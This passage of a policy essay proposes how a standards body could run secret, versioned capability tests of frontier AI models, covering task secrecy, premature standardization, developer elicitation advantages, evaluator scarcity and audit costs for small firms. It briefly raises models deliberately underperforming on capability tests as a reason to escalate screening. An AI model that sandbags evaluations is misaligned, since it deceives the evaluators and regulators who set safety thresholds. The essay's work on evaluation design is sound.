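The holder would also have to keep the tasks secret while testing. METR runs its private tasks on open-weight models only through hosting companies that don't retain the data. With closed models, the developer usually runs the computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes trials with Anthropic and UK AISI of a system that protects both sides' secrets, but the trials covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

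Secrecy makes bad tasks harder to find. Outsiders found the faults in SWE-bench Pro because they could read its tests. A second group of specialists, independent of both the holder and the developers, should therefore review every secret task before a release. When a version closes, the holder could publish the tasks that would not help an attacker. Outsiders would learn only then whether the test had been fair, but task writers would have a reason to be careful if they knew their tasks might be published.

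### Is it too soon to standardize?

Consistent practices for testing AI are still emerging, so a standard written now might force everyone to use a poor method and discourage evaluators from trying better ones. Paskov and colleagues raise this problem with their own proposal. They also worry that the existence of a standard could make people think the risks were under control, and that extra procedures could keep new evaluators out of the field.

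These are good reasons not to fix a single set of tasks for years, but to find out which methods work, researchers still need numbered versions, a record of changes and the number of attempts each model had. The body could issue its first two releases as trials, with published scores but no legal consequences. Evaluators could use other methods as long as they also ran the common test.

The objection is strongest for models that act on their own, where Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can yet justify the tests' assumptions. If they are right, a numerical threshold would imply more knowledge than anyone has. For that hazard, the body could first standardize what developers must report and set a threshold once the science improves.

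Countries may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Fort suggests that like-minded governments are best placed to agree on safety thresholds, because thresholds reflect attitudes to risk. A small group of countries could therefore start sooner than a worldwide body, though developers elsewhere would have less reason to accept the group's thresholds.

### Do outsiders know enough?

*International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that some developers claim they can test their own models better because they know how to get the best performance from them. This is plausible, since METR's experience with its two testing systems shows that a model can do worse because of the software an outside evaluator uses.

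Developers should have to disclose their best elicitation methods and their own highest score on tasks they are allowed to see. If a model scores 52 when an outside evaluator tests it and 65 when the developer tests it on the same tasks, the 65 should count. The release process could then use the developer's expertise to raise a score but never to lower one. A developer would have little incentive to report the higher score, so the rule would need audits of internal results and penalties for hiding them.

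Outsiders can also judge complicated evidence when they have access to it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared METR's public study of Anthropic with the company's threshold for automated AI research. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. She concluded on November 6 that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said that week only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and four days later it announced that it had.

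METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together. When a developer's own staff can't settle a question, their expertise is a poor reason to let them decide it, though it is still a good reason to ask for their evidence.

There are still too few qualified outsiders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* names only six private organizations that evaluate or red-team models: Apollo Research, Faculty, Gray Swan AI, Haize Labs, METR and VirtueAI. METR says it sometimes skips releases because of limited capacity. If the body couldn't staff a full test for every hazard twice a year, it would do better to start with one hazard, such as cyberattacks, than to run weak tests for all of them.

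### Would frequent revision hurt small firms?

Leading developers can afford repeated tests more easily than their smaller rivals, so they might welcome a demanding schedule. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. Two basic audits a year would cost $600,000 to $1.2 million. That is at most 0.24% of annual revenue for a company making $500 million, the level above which California's strictest duties apply, but 6% to 12% for a company making $10 million.

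Most small companies wouldn't need the full test. They could first run their models on a closed, cheaper version, and a clearly low score would end the process unless the model showed signs of underperforming on purpose. Models that scored near or above the threshold would then take the current secret version. If a levy based on revenue funded those tests, a small company with a strong model would face the same threshold as a large one but pay less.

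A small company whose model could help someone build a weapon should not be exempt because of its size, but it could get free access to the testing software and help from the body's engineers. Paskov and colleagues want test software that different organizations can run with little extra engineering, which would help both small developers and new evaluators. Two fixed release dates a year would also let them plan, and spare them a stream of changes that only a large company has the staff to follow.
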